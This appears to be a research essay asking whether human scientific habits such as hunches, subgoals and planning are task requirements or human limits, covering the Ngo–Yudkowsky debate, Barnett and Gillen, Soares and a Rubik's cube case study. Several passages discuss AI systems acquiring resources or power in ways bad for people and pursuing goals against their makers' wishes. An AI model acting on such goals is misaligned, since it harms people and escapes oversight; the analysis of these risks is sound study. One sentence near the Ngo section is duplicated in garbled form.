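# Whether human discovery processes tell us what cognition AI science requires

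## Background: how people discover things and what an AI scientist is

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules a drug company makes and tests. They make many of those decisions on intuition, often by looking at a structure and seeing whether they like it, because there are far too many possible molecules to test. More than 10⁶⁰ have roughly the properties of a drug, according to *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review. A traditional laboratory screening campaign tests between 50,000 and 500,000 compounds, according to *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*, another review from the same year. Even a campaign of 500,000 tests only about one in every 2 × 10⁵⁴ of the possible molecules.

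Human scientists follow hunches, set hard problems aside for a while, specialize, work in communities and plan toward goals. Some writers infer that an artificial scientist, such as a machine that discovers drugs, will have to do the same. Others think these habits have more to do with people than with science. A habit may reflect a task requirement, which is a feature that the problem makes necessary for any successful discoverer with a realistic budget, or a human limit, which is a bound on human memory, lifespan, computation or communication.

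It can be hard to tell what a chemist's hunch is based on. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to pick the fragments they would be willing to develop from a set of about 4,000. Fragments are small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs. The researchers then fitted statistical models to each chemist's picks to see which properties predicted them. For at least 17 of the 19, one or two properties were enough, such as the size of the molecule or the arrangement of its rings. The chemists believed they were using more, and often failed to name the ones that mattered. They also agreed very little about which fragments were good, and most of the agreement they did reach was about the bad ones.

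Any drug discoverer has to narrow down the candidates, so narrowing looks like a requirement of the task. Using only two properties to do this looks more like a human limit, but that isn't certain. Kutchukian and colleagues cite work in which simple rules that ignore most of the evidence predicted new cases better than a statistical method that used all of it.

A later experiment trained a machine on hunches of this kind. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, showed 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis pairs of molecules and asked them to choose one from each pair. A neural network learned to score molecules from more than 5,000 of these choices. Its predictions of the chemists' preferences reached about 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chemists agreed only moderately with one another,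 so near-perfect prediction was probably impossible. The network's rankings are something like hunches, because it produces them at once and without a chain of reasoning. But it learned them from chemists, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine trained only on test results would need anything similar.

### The stages of discovery

Researchers divide up the discovery process in different ways. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, sorts them by whether they automate ideation, execution, analysis, writing and review. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, concentrates on the middle of the process, from grouping things into categories to building causal models, and leaves out how scientists formulate problems and write papers. Six stages cover the whole process, and people use different habits in each.

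1. Choosing a problem. Scientists rely on taste and curiosity, and on a specialist's sense of which gaps in a field matter.
2. Forming hypotheses. Here they use expert intuition, a fast judgement that rests on patterns learned from many past cases, and sometimes incubation, which means setting a problem aside and later solving it more easily than if they had worked straight through.
3. Designing tests. They plan, asking in advance what each possible result would tell them.
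4. Running the tests. Manual skill counts for a lot here, as does dividing the work among people with different training.
5. Judging the results. They draw on experience of how experiments go wrong, and on colleagues who are keen to find the mistake.
6. Convincing others. They publish, argue, review one another's papers and repeat one another's experiments, all of which takes a community.

Real projects constantly return to earlier stages. A strange result at the fifth stage may send a chemist back to the second, or show that the original problem was the wrong one.

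### Search and its parts

Langley describes most of the middle stages as search. The hypothesis space is the set of all candidate answers to a question. For someone who has forgotten the code to a four-dial bicycle lock, it contains 10,000 codes. For a chemist interested in stable molecules of up to 17 atoms, built from a handful of common elements, it contains 166.4 billion molecules, the number one project listed, according to *Target discovery and drug design*. People rarely list every candidate. Instead, a search begins from a starting point and applies operators, which are moves that turn one candidate into another, such as adding an atom to a molecule.

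Unguided search tries candidates in random or fixed order, without favouring the likelier ones. At one try per second, it opens the bicycle lock in under three hours but would need more than 5,000 years to try all 166.4 billion molecules.

A heuristic is a fallible rule that steers the search toward promising candidates. BACON, a program that Langley wrote around 1980, shows how much a crude one can do. BACON looked for scientific laws by combining measured quantities until it found a combination whose value stayed constant. Two of its rules were roughly these: if one quantity rises while another falls, try multiplying them; if they rise together, try dividing one by the other. Langley reports that the program changed one variable at a time and in this way arrived at the ideal gas law, among others. In outline, the route is short:

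- Keep the amount of gas and its temperature fixed. Pressure *P* falls as volume *V* rises, so try *PV*. It stays constant.
- Change the temperature *T*, measured from absolute zero. Now *PV* rises with *T*, so try *PV/T*. That stays constant.
- Change the amount of gas *n*. *PV/T* rises with *n*, so try *PV/nT*, which is the same for every measurement.

The program never has to check the many other formulas containing those four letters, but these two rules would fail to find a law of a different shape, such as a sine wave.

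A search also needs a checker, which is a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. BACON's checker was trivial, since it only tested whether a number stayed the same. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Drug chemists use laboratory tests, which cost more and are less conclusive. Sometimes the checker is a human judge, which can be slow. Other mathematicians needed months to verify the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

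A subgoal is an intermediate result that a searcher pursues because it helps reach another. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, wrote out a proof of the theorem in Lean. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way, few of which anyone would want for their own sake.

Consequentialist planning means predicting the outcomes of possible actions and choosing those that lead to a target outcome. For example, a chemist who can make only one more compound might consider three candidates, work out what the test could show for each, and make the one most likely to bring a usable drug closer. When BACON multiplied pressure by volume, it applied a rule that matched a pattern in the data, without predicting where that step would lead. Pursuing subgoals doesn't always involve planning either, because a searcher can work through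 a list that someone else wrote.

### The kinds of AI scientist in use in 2026

The simplest kind is the narrow predictor, a model trained to answer one type of question. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, reports that its makers have released predicted structures for over two hundred million proteins, and that more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. Such a model can be faster than any experiment at answering its type of question, but it can't answer other types. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that people define a predictor's problem, select its training data and decide what counts as success. The predictor doesn't design experiments or identify poor questions.

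A system that pairs a proposer with an automatic checker can improve on its first guess. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write programs, scores each program automatically and builds new ones from the best. The checker can also be a physical experiment. King describes Eve, a robot scientist for early drug discovery, which chose compounds, tested them with laboratory robots and used the results to choose the next ones. These systems can go through far more candidates than a person could, but they are limited to the checker they have. Eve could use only the tests that people had set up for it. Manyika cites a similar finding by the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues that AlphaEvolve is good at constructing mathematical objects at scale but falters when nobody can turn the problem into a smooth score for it to improve.

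An AI research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can propose ideas, run experiments and write up results. It can also operate simpler kinds of AI, such as specialized prediction and design models. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude used such models, built by other people, to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, with a budget of up to $10,000 per target. General models are now nearly as common in biology as the specialized tools. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, close to the share for tools like AlphaFold.

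There is more disagreement about what an agent can't do alone. King makes the practical objections that most agents still depend on objectives people set, and that they can invent references or produce plausible hypotheses that no experiment supports. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further, arguing that the shortcomings are inherent in how developers train and deploy these systems, so more scale or better tools won't remove them. The examples here fit the paper's observation that AI succeeds mainly on problems people have already stated well. It is much harder to establish whether this limit is permanent, and a record of current systems' difficulties isn't enough to do so.

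Teams of agents divide the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the largest example so far, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They finished in 28.7 hours, while the first attempt had taken dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. Nobody steered the team during the run, but the theorem was already known to be true, and the researchers gave the team 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas proved in the earlier effort at the start.

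Agents in a team have the added difficulty of keeping track of one another. Early attempts at the first Lean proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together well when one can treat another as a tool, with clear requests and replies, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no hierarchy. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that human experts are still in charge of scientific teams such as Google's Co-Scientist, in which agents propose and criticize biomedical hypotheses.

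King would reserve the name "AI Scientist" for a system that joins most of the stages into one loop. King also grades autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 3 system runs its own experiments on a question people have set, while a level 5 system finds the important questions itself. King judged in August 2026 that existing systems rarely find important questions themselves, so all four kinds depend on people most at the first of the six stages.

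### Human limits and what AI has instead

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths has built a theory of human intelligence on limits of time, computation and communication. Limits of memory also matter here, because much of the argument about intuition and specialization depends on how much one person can hold in memory.

- Memory: people can attend to only a few things at once, and forget much of what they read. A language model works from a context, the text it can take into account at one time. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, test hardware for AI agents with contexts of 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is several long books. Having a fact in the context doesn't guarantee that the model makes good use of it.
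- Lifespan: a medicinal chemist needs many years to build up expertise, and a successor has to start again. Engineers can copy a trained model as often as they have chips to run it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that hardware produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, day and night.
- Computation: a brain can't be enlarged when a problem turns out to be hard. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, by Epoch AI's estimate of November 2026.
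- Communication: people pass on what they know through talk and papers, slowly and with losses. The 1,000 agents in the Fermat experiment claimed tasks and shared notes through a single database that all of them could read.

AI is also limited, by money and electricity among other things, and $10,000 per protein target is a significant expense for most laboratories. But these limits differ from human ones, so a habit that helps people cope with a human limit may be unnecessary in a machine.

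### Why the answer bears on goals

Of these habits, planning toward a goal matters most for safety, because a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world may choose some that its makers would not want. Manyika describes two prominent computer scientists who would rather not use such systems in science. Yoshua Bengio is developing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it, and Stuart Russell also favours designs that answer questions rather than take actions.

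We can't tell from a definition whether that will work. King adopts a standard textbook definition of AI as the study of agents that act to achieve their goals, and describes an AI Scientist as such an agent. Every AI scientist then pursues goals by definition, and AlphaFold doesn't count as one because it chooses no actions, even though it is useful to millions of scientists.

If discovery itself requires planning, Bengio's design will be limited in the science it can do, and laboratories that want the best science will have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals. If people plan mainly because their trials are few and their lives short, AI may be able to do much of science without planning. The need for planning could also differ by stage. A machine might form hypotheses well with no goal beyond answering the current question, but still need to plan when choosing which expensive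 experiment to run next.

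## The arguments from human science to AI science, step by step

Two arguments support the claim that capable AI scientists will pursue goals. One starts from how people make discoveries, and the other starts from what makes large scientific projects hard. A third argument also starts from people but reaches the opposite conclusion. Numbering each argument's premises makes it easier to find the step where a fact about humans becomes a claim about machines.

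### People pursue goals, so AI will too

In September 2021, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in an online chat how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo suggested that an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less agentic, meaning roughly that it would have fewer large ambitions and less ability to pursue them for long. Their test case was an AI trained to prove theorems, which Ngo expected could go far beyond human ability without having any goals in the real world.

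Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that theorem proving has more in common with other tasks than Ngo realized, because people prove theorems by reusing reasoning that evolved for making stone tools and dealing with one another. He called the shared part "deep problem-solving patterns" and compared it to driving, where you can't make a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones. He also said that human mathematics is "very much about goals", since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

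In its simplest form, the inference from people to machines goes like this:

1. People make discoveries by pursuing goals and breaking them into subgoals.
2. Discovery is hard for everyone, machines included.
3. Whatever people need to overcome that difficulty, a machine will need too.
4. So an AI that can make discoveries will pursue goals and subgoals.

Premise 3 extends the fact about humans to machines, but it doesn't follow from the first two premises. For example, finding a protein's shape was hard for everyone, and people did it by planning a series of experiments. AlphaFold predicts shapes without planning any experiments, although it learned from shapes that people had found through experiments.

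Yudkowsky's own position was less crude, and was mostly about what developers will build first with methods like today's rather than what is possible in principle. In a second conversation three days later, he also gave a reason to expect goals in any capable system. A person who moves from one environment to a very different one finds food in both, so something inside people must, in effect, be searching for actions that lead to food. On this view, people contain "fragments of consequentialism", and their actions work only to the extent that these fragments approximate real consequentialism.

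If that is right, human scientists are one example of a general rule. But the food example only shows that people can reach one outcome from many starting points, and proving a theorem may not take the same ability. Yudkowsky admitted that he had had little luck explaining the deep patterns to anyone. Part of the case therefore rested on the claim that people who don't know what two skills have in common predictably overestimate how easily the skills can be separated.

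Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction, because we tend to lump human abilities together as long as we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. Someone who had never heard of separate brain areas for sight and hearing, he said, would be more inclined to assume that any mind must both see and hear. This is a difficulty for premise 3, because until recently scientific ability had only appeared in minds that also pursue goals.

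a real difficulty for premise 3, because until recently scientific ability and the pursuit of goals had only ever turned up in the same heads.

Ngo also gave reasons why people might be so driven by goals that have little to do with discovery:

- Evolution hardly optimized human brains for science. Ngo inferred that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.
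- The genome passes on very little knowledge, so each person has to work out again what their parents already knew. This pushed people toward general abilities that cope with new tasks, and Ngo counted it as a reason that humans are more agentic than they would otherwise have been. Neural networks don't face the same bottleneck.
- Human drives come from ancestors who had to survive all day and didn't solve mathematics problems. Ngo thought that without these evolved emotions and rewards we would be much safer and not much worse at recognizing patterns. Mathematics, in Ngo's view, depends more on recognizing patterns than running a company does, which takes motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

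Yudkowsky accepted the first point in a broad sense and called the genome's effect indisputable, but he denied that people seek power only because it resembles what they evolved to do. Ngo agreed that there were other reasons. Yudkowsky saw those other reasons as the trouble, since removing five causes of a problem doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

Ngo's replies weaken the case that an AI mathematician must have ambitions in the world, but they do little to weaken the case that it must pursue subgoals within a proof. Evolved drives may explain why a scientist wants fame or power, but a mathematician with no appetites or rivals would still need intermediate results to complete a long proof.

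The point about evolution is also consistent with more than one conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses it to argue that AI is unlikely to stall for long at the level of the best human scientists, because nothing suggests their level is near a ceiling. Ngo could agree and still expect an AI that surpasses those scientists to be less agentic.

### From theorems to experiments

Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might prove a theorem mildly out of human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. It might instead learn a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns through self-play, and a wide enough memory and a deep enough search might then be enough. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, and thought such a system would need an outer program to direct the search, like the one in the game-playing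 AI AlphaZero, though that program might not have to be agentic.

This concession means premise 3 doesn't hold as a general rule. If memory and search can replace the way people do mathematics, then the task doesn't require the human way. Ngo wanted more than this, namely an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and still lacks goals in the world.

Yudkowsky thought science would be harder to separate from agency than theorem proving, and the two of them identified three factors:

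1. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, while a computer can check a formal proof.
2. Scientific hypotheses are about the real world, so the AI has to model the real world at all.
3. Many kinds of science require someone to think up experiments. Yudkowsky described this as planning, since it means searching for a setup whose consequences will differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

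Ngo replied that the second and third factors are matters of degree. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and data from a particle collider is very different from what a body sees and hears as it moves around the world. He thought an AI could have a little ability to reason about its effects on the world without having a lot. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of this reasoning matters less than the machinery needed to do any of it. People in the 16th century, he argued, would have found it almost as hard to make one mRNA vaccine as to make millions. But he granted that an AI that only analyzes data it had no part in producing may be less dangerous than one that does active science.

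They also disagreed about whether training can limit how far an ability extends. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a week or a month. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

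### Hard tasks call for planning

Two of the three factors have nothing to do with people, which suggests an argument that starts from the task. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, make one. They consider AI that could replace human researchers, or dramatically speed them up, on projects as large as curing cancer. Their argument has roughly this form:

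1. Such a project allows an enormous number of sequences of actions, and very few of them succeed.
2. Nobody knows the right sequence in advance, so we can only specify the task by its outcome.
3. The obstacles along the way are new and varied, so the AI can't have memorized a strategy for each.
4. An AI that succeeds anyway must work out strategies as it meets the obstacles, and must be able to recognize which ones lead to the outcome.
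5. So its behavior will be approximately consequentialist, or well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome.

Baking illustrates the second premise. You can give someone exact instructions for a cake, or ask for a cake and let them work out the steps. With cancer, we can only make the second kind of request, because we can describe success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but can't specify the steps to achieve it.

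Barnett and Gillen define a consequentialist goal formally. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

I(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another, and ε is a small number. Once you know the outcome, you learn almost nothing more about whether the AI succeeded from what it did earlier. To judge whether it kept a constraint such as "never lie to a patient", however, you need to know what it did, and the outcome adds almost nothing. An AI can have both a goal and constraints, just as a chess player tries to reach checkmate within the rules.

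The fourth premise rests partly on how much computation it takes to plan for every obstacle in advance. Suppose a project meets 20 obstacles in a row, each of which can take ten forms, and the right response depends on everything that came before. A complete plan would need more than 10²⁰ responses. An AI that waits to see each obstacle has to work out only 20. Waiting also helps with obstacles nobody foresaw, provided the AI still has some representation of the outcome it is after.

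None of these premises is about people, so the argument does not depend on what Barnett and Gillen say about people. They call the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb, an "intuition pump", and they add examples such as the Apollo program and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They also describe people as approximate consequentialists, who often give up but have still reshaped the world.

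The estimate of the task's difficulty does depend on a fact about humans, because its lower bound is the work that thousands of people have already put into cancer over decades. But that bound reflects human abilities. A machine may find some of the obstacles familiar or missing altogether, just as anyone with AlphaFold can now skip many of the experiments once needed to determine protein shapes. The first and third premises could therefore be truer of human cancer research than of a machine's.

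Barnett and Gillen don't claim that the AI would plan perfectly or pursue its outcome by any means necessary, and they allow for constraints on its behavior. Their conclusion also excludes easier work, such as writing relatively simple code, which they think AI can do safely.

### Where the difficulty lies

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a blog post that paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, locates the difficulty in the search for a plan rather than in the AI's character. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, Wentworth thinks most of the plans near the top would involve consequentialists acquiring resources, often in ways that are bad for people. If so, an AI that only answered questions would tend to recommend such plans.

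Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument clearly fails if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a chess grandmaster". Ngo guessed that it also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and conceded for the sake of argument that it works for taking over the galaxy. Whether it works for curing cancer must therefore depend on something specific to that task. Ngo suggested that less agentic systems might beat humans at curing cancer, even if doing so takes a lot of agency for humans, because humans are badly optimized for abstract thinking. That is also why computers beat us so easily at chess.

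Another commenter proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the threshold should be cancer and not tasks half or ten times as tricky. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure that, and without one we can't tell which kinds of science the argument from the task covers.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a related argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023). AI at the time was bad at long projects and didn't seem to want much, and Soares called these more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" in a "behaviorist" sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering toward it despite all sorts of obstacles, whatever is going on inside. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say it did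 if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

Soares reasons that a long project in a surprising world will run into many obstacles, and a system whose goal shifts after each one won't finish. Soares cites human wants as supporting evidence, since evolution arrived at the same method, but doubts that the details of human emotion will recur in AI. MIRI later claimed an even closer link, calling long-term problem-solving "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior" and citing the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics constantly but always plays to win.

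*The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the term "wantlike" to the behavior of amoebas and thermostats. An argument that covers thermostats doesn't depend on human scientists. But the more broadly the term is used, the less we learn from applying it to an AI scientist, because it also covers things as harmless as thermostats.

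Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a system can be good at identifying which action would produce the most of X without wanting X, since it might do this just as well for Y. Christiano also expected more capable AI to want things, but thought this would come from training on reward in many different settings and had little to do with long tasks in particular. AI was already getting better at long tasks, and Christiano asked Soares to name one that it couldn't do until it wanted something.

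Others asked whether the AI itself has to hold the goal. Soares had argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a series of biology experiments, because the tree of possible results and responses grows too fast, so something has to reason as the results come in. A commenter replied that people could ask the AI for the next good action each time. If they rated each hour of its work by how promising it looked, the AI might learn to aim for good ratings rather than for the distant outcome. The commenter acknowledged that this could make the AI less effective. Another suggested that an AI might design a rocket in one pass, the way a language model answers a question, while human engineers built the prototypes, noticed what was wrong and revised the request.

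According to these objections, something has to keep the project on course, but it doesn't have to be the AI. The same reply can be made to Barnett and Gillen's fourth premise. The Fermat experiment is an intermediate case, because people had chosen the theorem and the milestones, but nobody steered the agents during the run.

Steven Byrnes reviewed Soares's post in December 2024. He thought its useful insight was that safety researchers are reassured by AI that doesn't pursue long-term goals on its own, while investors see the same fact as a problem to fix. He didn't think it followed that we are doomed, because an AI might want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, its wants might not extend to betraying people, or developers might choose to keep people in the loop.

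### People manage without a planner, so AI can too

Human science also provides material for the opposite conclusion. Medicinal chemists pick molecules because they like the look of them, and nobody directs science as a whole. Someone could argue as follows:

1. People make many discoveries on hunches, without working out where their choices will lead.
2. Scientific communities make progress although nobody steers them.
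3. Whatever human science can do without, AI science can do without too.
4. So AI science doesn't need a planner.

The third premise is again the step from humans to machines, but it has one advantage over its counterpart in the first argument. A single real case of discovery without planning would show that planning isn't always necessary, whereas no number of examples of scientists who plan could show that it always is.

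Human science is probably not such a case, though. Even when nobody plans for the whole community, individual scientists plan as they apply for grants, choose their next experiment and try to publish before their rivals. The same science looks planned within one laboratory and unplanned across the whole field, so the first argument and this one can draw opposite conclusions from it. Some projects, including the Manhattan Project, also had people directing them from the top.

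Hunches are also hard to separate from planning. A chemist's hunch may take no planning at the moment it occurs, but the chemist has spent years on projects that did. Even the neural network trained to score molecules at Novartis, though it does no planning, learned from the preferences of chemists who plan. Yudkowsky could add that hunches work only because they approximate consequentialism. To test whether hunches are enough by themselves, we would need a discoverer that has them but has never relied on anyone's planning, and no human scientist qualifies.

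## How to tell a requirement of the task from a limit of the human

To judge whether an AI scientist will need a particular human habit, we first need to work out which habits could come from which human limits.

### What the limits could explain

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, starts from three limits and derives a group of human traits from each:

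- Limited time means learning from little data. People who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived, and even a lifetime of study offers less than a million hours of experience. People therefore rely on strong prior expectations about what the answer will look like, which researchers call inductive biases. Developers can often just give a machine more data. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, which would take about 5,000 years to read aloud.
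- Limited computation means that one brain of fixed size has to handle everything. Griffiths thinks this is why people break problems into parts, set subgoals and reuse old solutions.
- Limited communication means that nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. People make up for this with teaching, language and cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones worked out. Griffiths counts scientific journals and the division of labor among the results.

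The limits also make each other worse. A slow brain matters more when time is short, and poor communication makes it harder to share the thinking with other people.

Machines can face these limits too, and Griffiths doesn't claim otherwise. Particle physics and cosmology have very little data of some kinds, so an AI working on them would also have to learn from little data. A space probe with a small power supply and a slow radio link to Earth might face all three limits at once. Humans have to learn from little data because their lives are short, but in cosmology the subject requires it as well. Showing that a human limit would produce a trait is therefore not enough to rule out that the task requires it too.

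### Thinking as a cost

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the idea into a method for modeling the mind. They assume that people make the best use of the limited resources they have. Out of all the heuristics *h* that a brain is able to carry out, the best one for a situation maximizes

E[*u*(result) | *h*] − E[cost | *h*]

Here *u* measures how good the result is, the cost term measures the time and mental effort that *h* takes, and E is the average over what might happen. Without the cost term, this would be the classical theory of rational choice, which assumes that thinking takes no time or effort.

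Suppose someone who hopes to win at least $5 can choose one of seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, and the person takes it without looking at the other five. If looking at the rest would add $1 to the expected winnings but take effort the person values at $2, stopping is the best choice. Stopping there would be a mistake for a computer that can read all five for a cent, because it faces the same gambles but can examine them with much less effort.

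Lieder and Griffiths note that large changes in the limits may require redoing the analysis. Learning can change the limits even when the hardware stays the same. In the discussion after a talk, Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, accepted the example of someone who learns calculus, which adds to the computations they can perform and so can change which strategy is best.

In this method, a researcher describes the problem, guesses which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes, works out the best algorithm under those assumptions, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. The last step leaves a lot of freedom, because the researcher can often make a habit look sensible by changing how much time and effort the operations are assumed to take. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how close people come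 to the best use of their resources. Some habits, like the evolved drives that Ngo thought scientists could do without, may be neither task requirements nor good ways of coping with a limit.

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) tested whether people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. In their example, someone who rarely goes straight from work to the post office may find it easier to plan a route through a familiar café. They gave 806 participants routes to plan on 30 networks. Their theory predicted people's subgoals better than two rival theories of what subgoals are for, but a simple rule of picking places that lie on many of the shortest routes predicted them better still.

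Correa and colleagues also simulated three ways of crossing a small grid, with and without a subgoal at the halfway point. The subgoal reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, because a random walker often reaches the goal without passing through the middle. Whether a subgoal helps therefore depends on the searcher as well as the problem.

### Four tests

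We can put four questions to any feature of human discovery:

1. Derivation: does the feature follow from the problem at any realistic budget? If you can derive it without mentioning people, it is probably a task requirement.
2. Removal: does the feature disappear when you lift the human limit? If it does, the limit was at least part of the reason for it.
3. Convergence: does the feature appear in systems built differently from people? If it keeps turning up, the problem is the likeliest thing they have in common.
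4. Substitution: can something else do the same job at a price AI can pay? If so, the task may require the job without requiring the feature.

### The Rubik's cube

We can apply the tests to whether solving the Rubik's Cube requires subgoals. The cube is a good case because people and machines solve it in very different ways and we know exactly how hard it is. It has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Griffiths reports that the fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side first. The whole method fits in a short booklet. But Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) proved in *God's Number is 20* that no position needs more than 20 moves.

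Derivation can partly show that a requirement comes from the task. A Rubik's Cube solver that tried every sequence of up to 20 moves might have to visit all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. If it knew one position halfway along a 20-move solution, it could instead do two searches of 10 moves each. From the counts that Rokicki and colleagues give, about 250 billion positions lie within 10 moves of any starting point, so the two searches would visit at most 500 billion, roughly 86 million times fewer. The saving comes from the cube itself and would be the same for a person or a machine.

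The solver still has to find the halfway position, though. A computer with room for a few hundred billion positions can get the same saving without choosing a subgoal, by searching outward from the scrambled cube and the solved cube at once until the two searches meet. So the cube requires a solver to avoid looking at most positions, and subgoals are one way to do that.

For removal, Griffiths points to the 20-move result. He writes that computing has identified the shortest path from every position, and that these paths sit in "a gigantic lookup table". If so, enough computation would eliminate the need for subgoals. But Rokicki and colleagues didn't make such a table. They already knew of a position that needs 20 moves, so for every other position they only had to find a solution of 20 moves or fewer, not necessarily the shortest. This took the equivalent of 35 years on a good desktop computer.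 At the speeds they report, finding the shortest solutions would have taken 500 times as long, or about 17,500 years. A table that gave only the best next move for each position, at one byte per move, would fill 43 million terabytes before any savings from symmetry.

The team also began by breaking the problem into parts, dividing the positions into 2.2 billion sets that were each small enough to fit in a PC's memory. They used symmetry and overlaps to cut the number of sets they had to solve to 56 million. The team needed these parts for much the same reason that people need subgoals, which is that memory is limited. However, the parts aren't steps toward solving a single cube, as a person's subgoals are.

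Griffiths's point holds in a weaker form, because a program by Richard Korf finds the shortest solution for one cube at a time without using subgoals. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018) report in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* that the program examines 122 billion positions on average, and that it took more than six days when they ran it on a fully scrambled cube. Lifting the limit on computation removes the need for subgoals here, though few people would use that much computation to solve a Rubik's Cube.

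McAleer and colleagues also provide the best evidence on convergence. Their program, DeepCube, learned without human solutions by starting from a solved cube, scrambling it, and estimating how far each scrambled position was from the end. After 44 hours of training, it solved all 640 test cubes. DeepCube often completed a 2×2×2 corner about halfway through and then paired up edge and corner pieces before placing them, as advanced human solvers do. Each of its 14 most common three-move sequences consisted of one move, a different move, and then the reverse of the first. Human methods use this pattern too, and McAleer and colleagues explain that it is necessary for moving particular pieces without disturbing the others.

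The three-move pattern is strong evidence, since McAleer and colleagues counted it across all 640 solutions and can explain why the cube requires it. The completed corner is weaker evidence for subgoals, because they show one example and don't report how often it happened. More importantly, DeepCube doesn't choose the corner as a target. It looks ahead, follows its estimates of the distance to the solved state, and completes corners along the way, so a solution can have stages that the solver never aimed for.

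Those estimates also let a machine do without subgoals. With them, DeepCube examined an average of only 1,136 positions per cube, against Korf's 122 billion. Its median solution was 30 moves, counting a half turn as two moves, and by that count no cube needs more than 26. It needed two days of training and a median of ten minutes per cube. The fastest solver in the comparison, Herbert Kociemba's program, does use a subgoal. It first brings the cube into a smaller family of positions that are easy to solve, and it finishes in under a second. People designed that intermediate step using the mathematics of the cube.

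### Are subgoals necessary?

Griffiths concludes from such cases that forming subgoals is "not a necessary part of intelligence", because a solver with enough computation can plan all the way to the final goal. That is true of a solver with unlimited computation, but no such solver exists. Griffiths had himself said a year earlier that every realistic agent, human or computer, has limited computation.

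The condition is also harder to meet in science than with the cube. There are far more drug-like molecules than cube positions. A cube solver also knows exactly what each move will do, while a chemist often has to run an experiment to find out. If nobody can predict the result, more computation won't let anyone plan the later steps in detail, except by preparing for every possible result.

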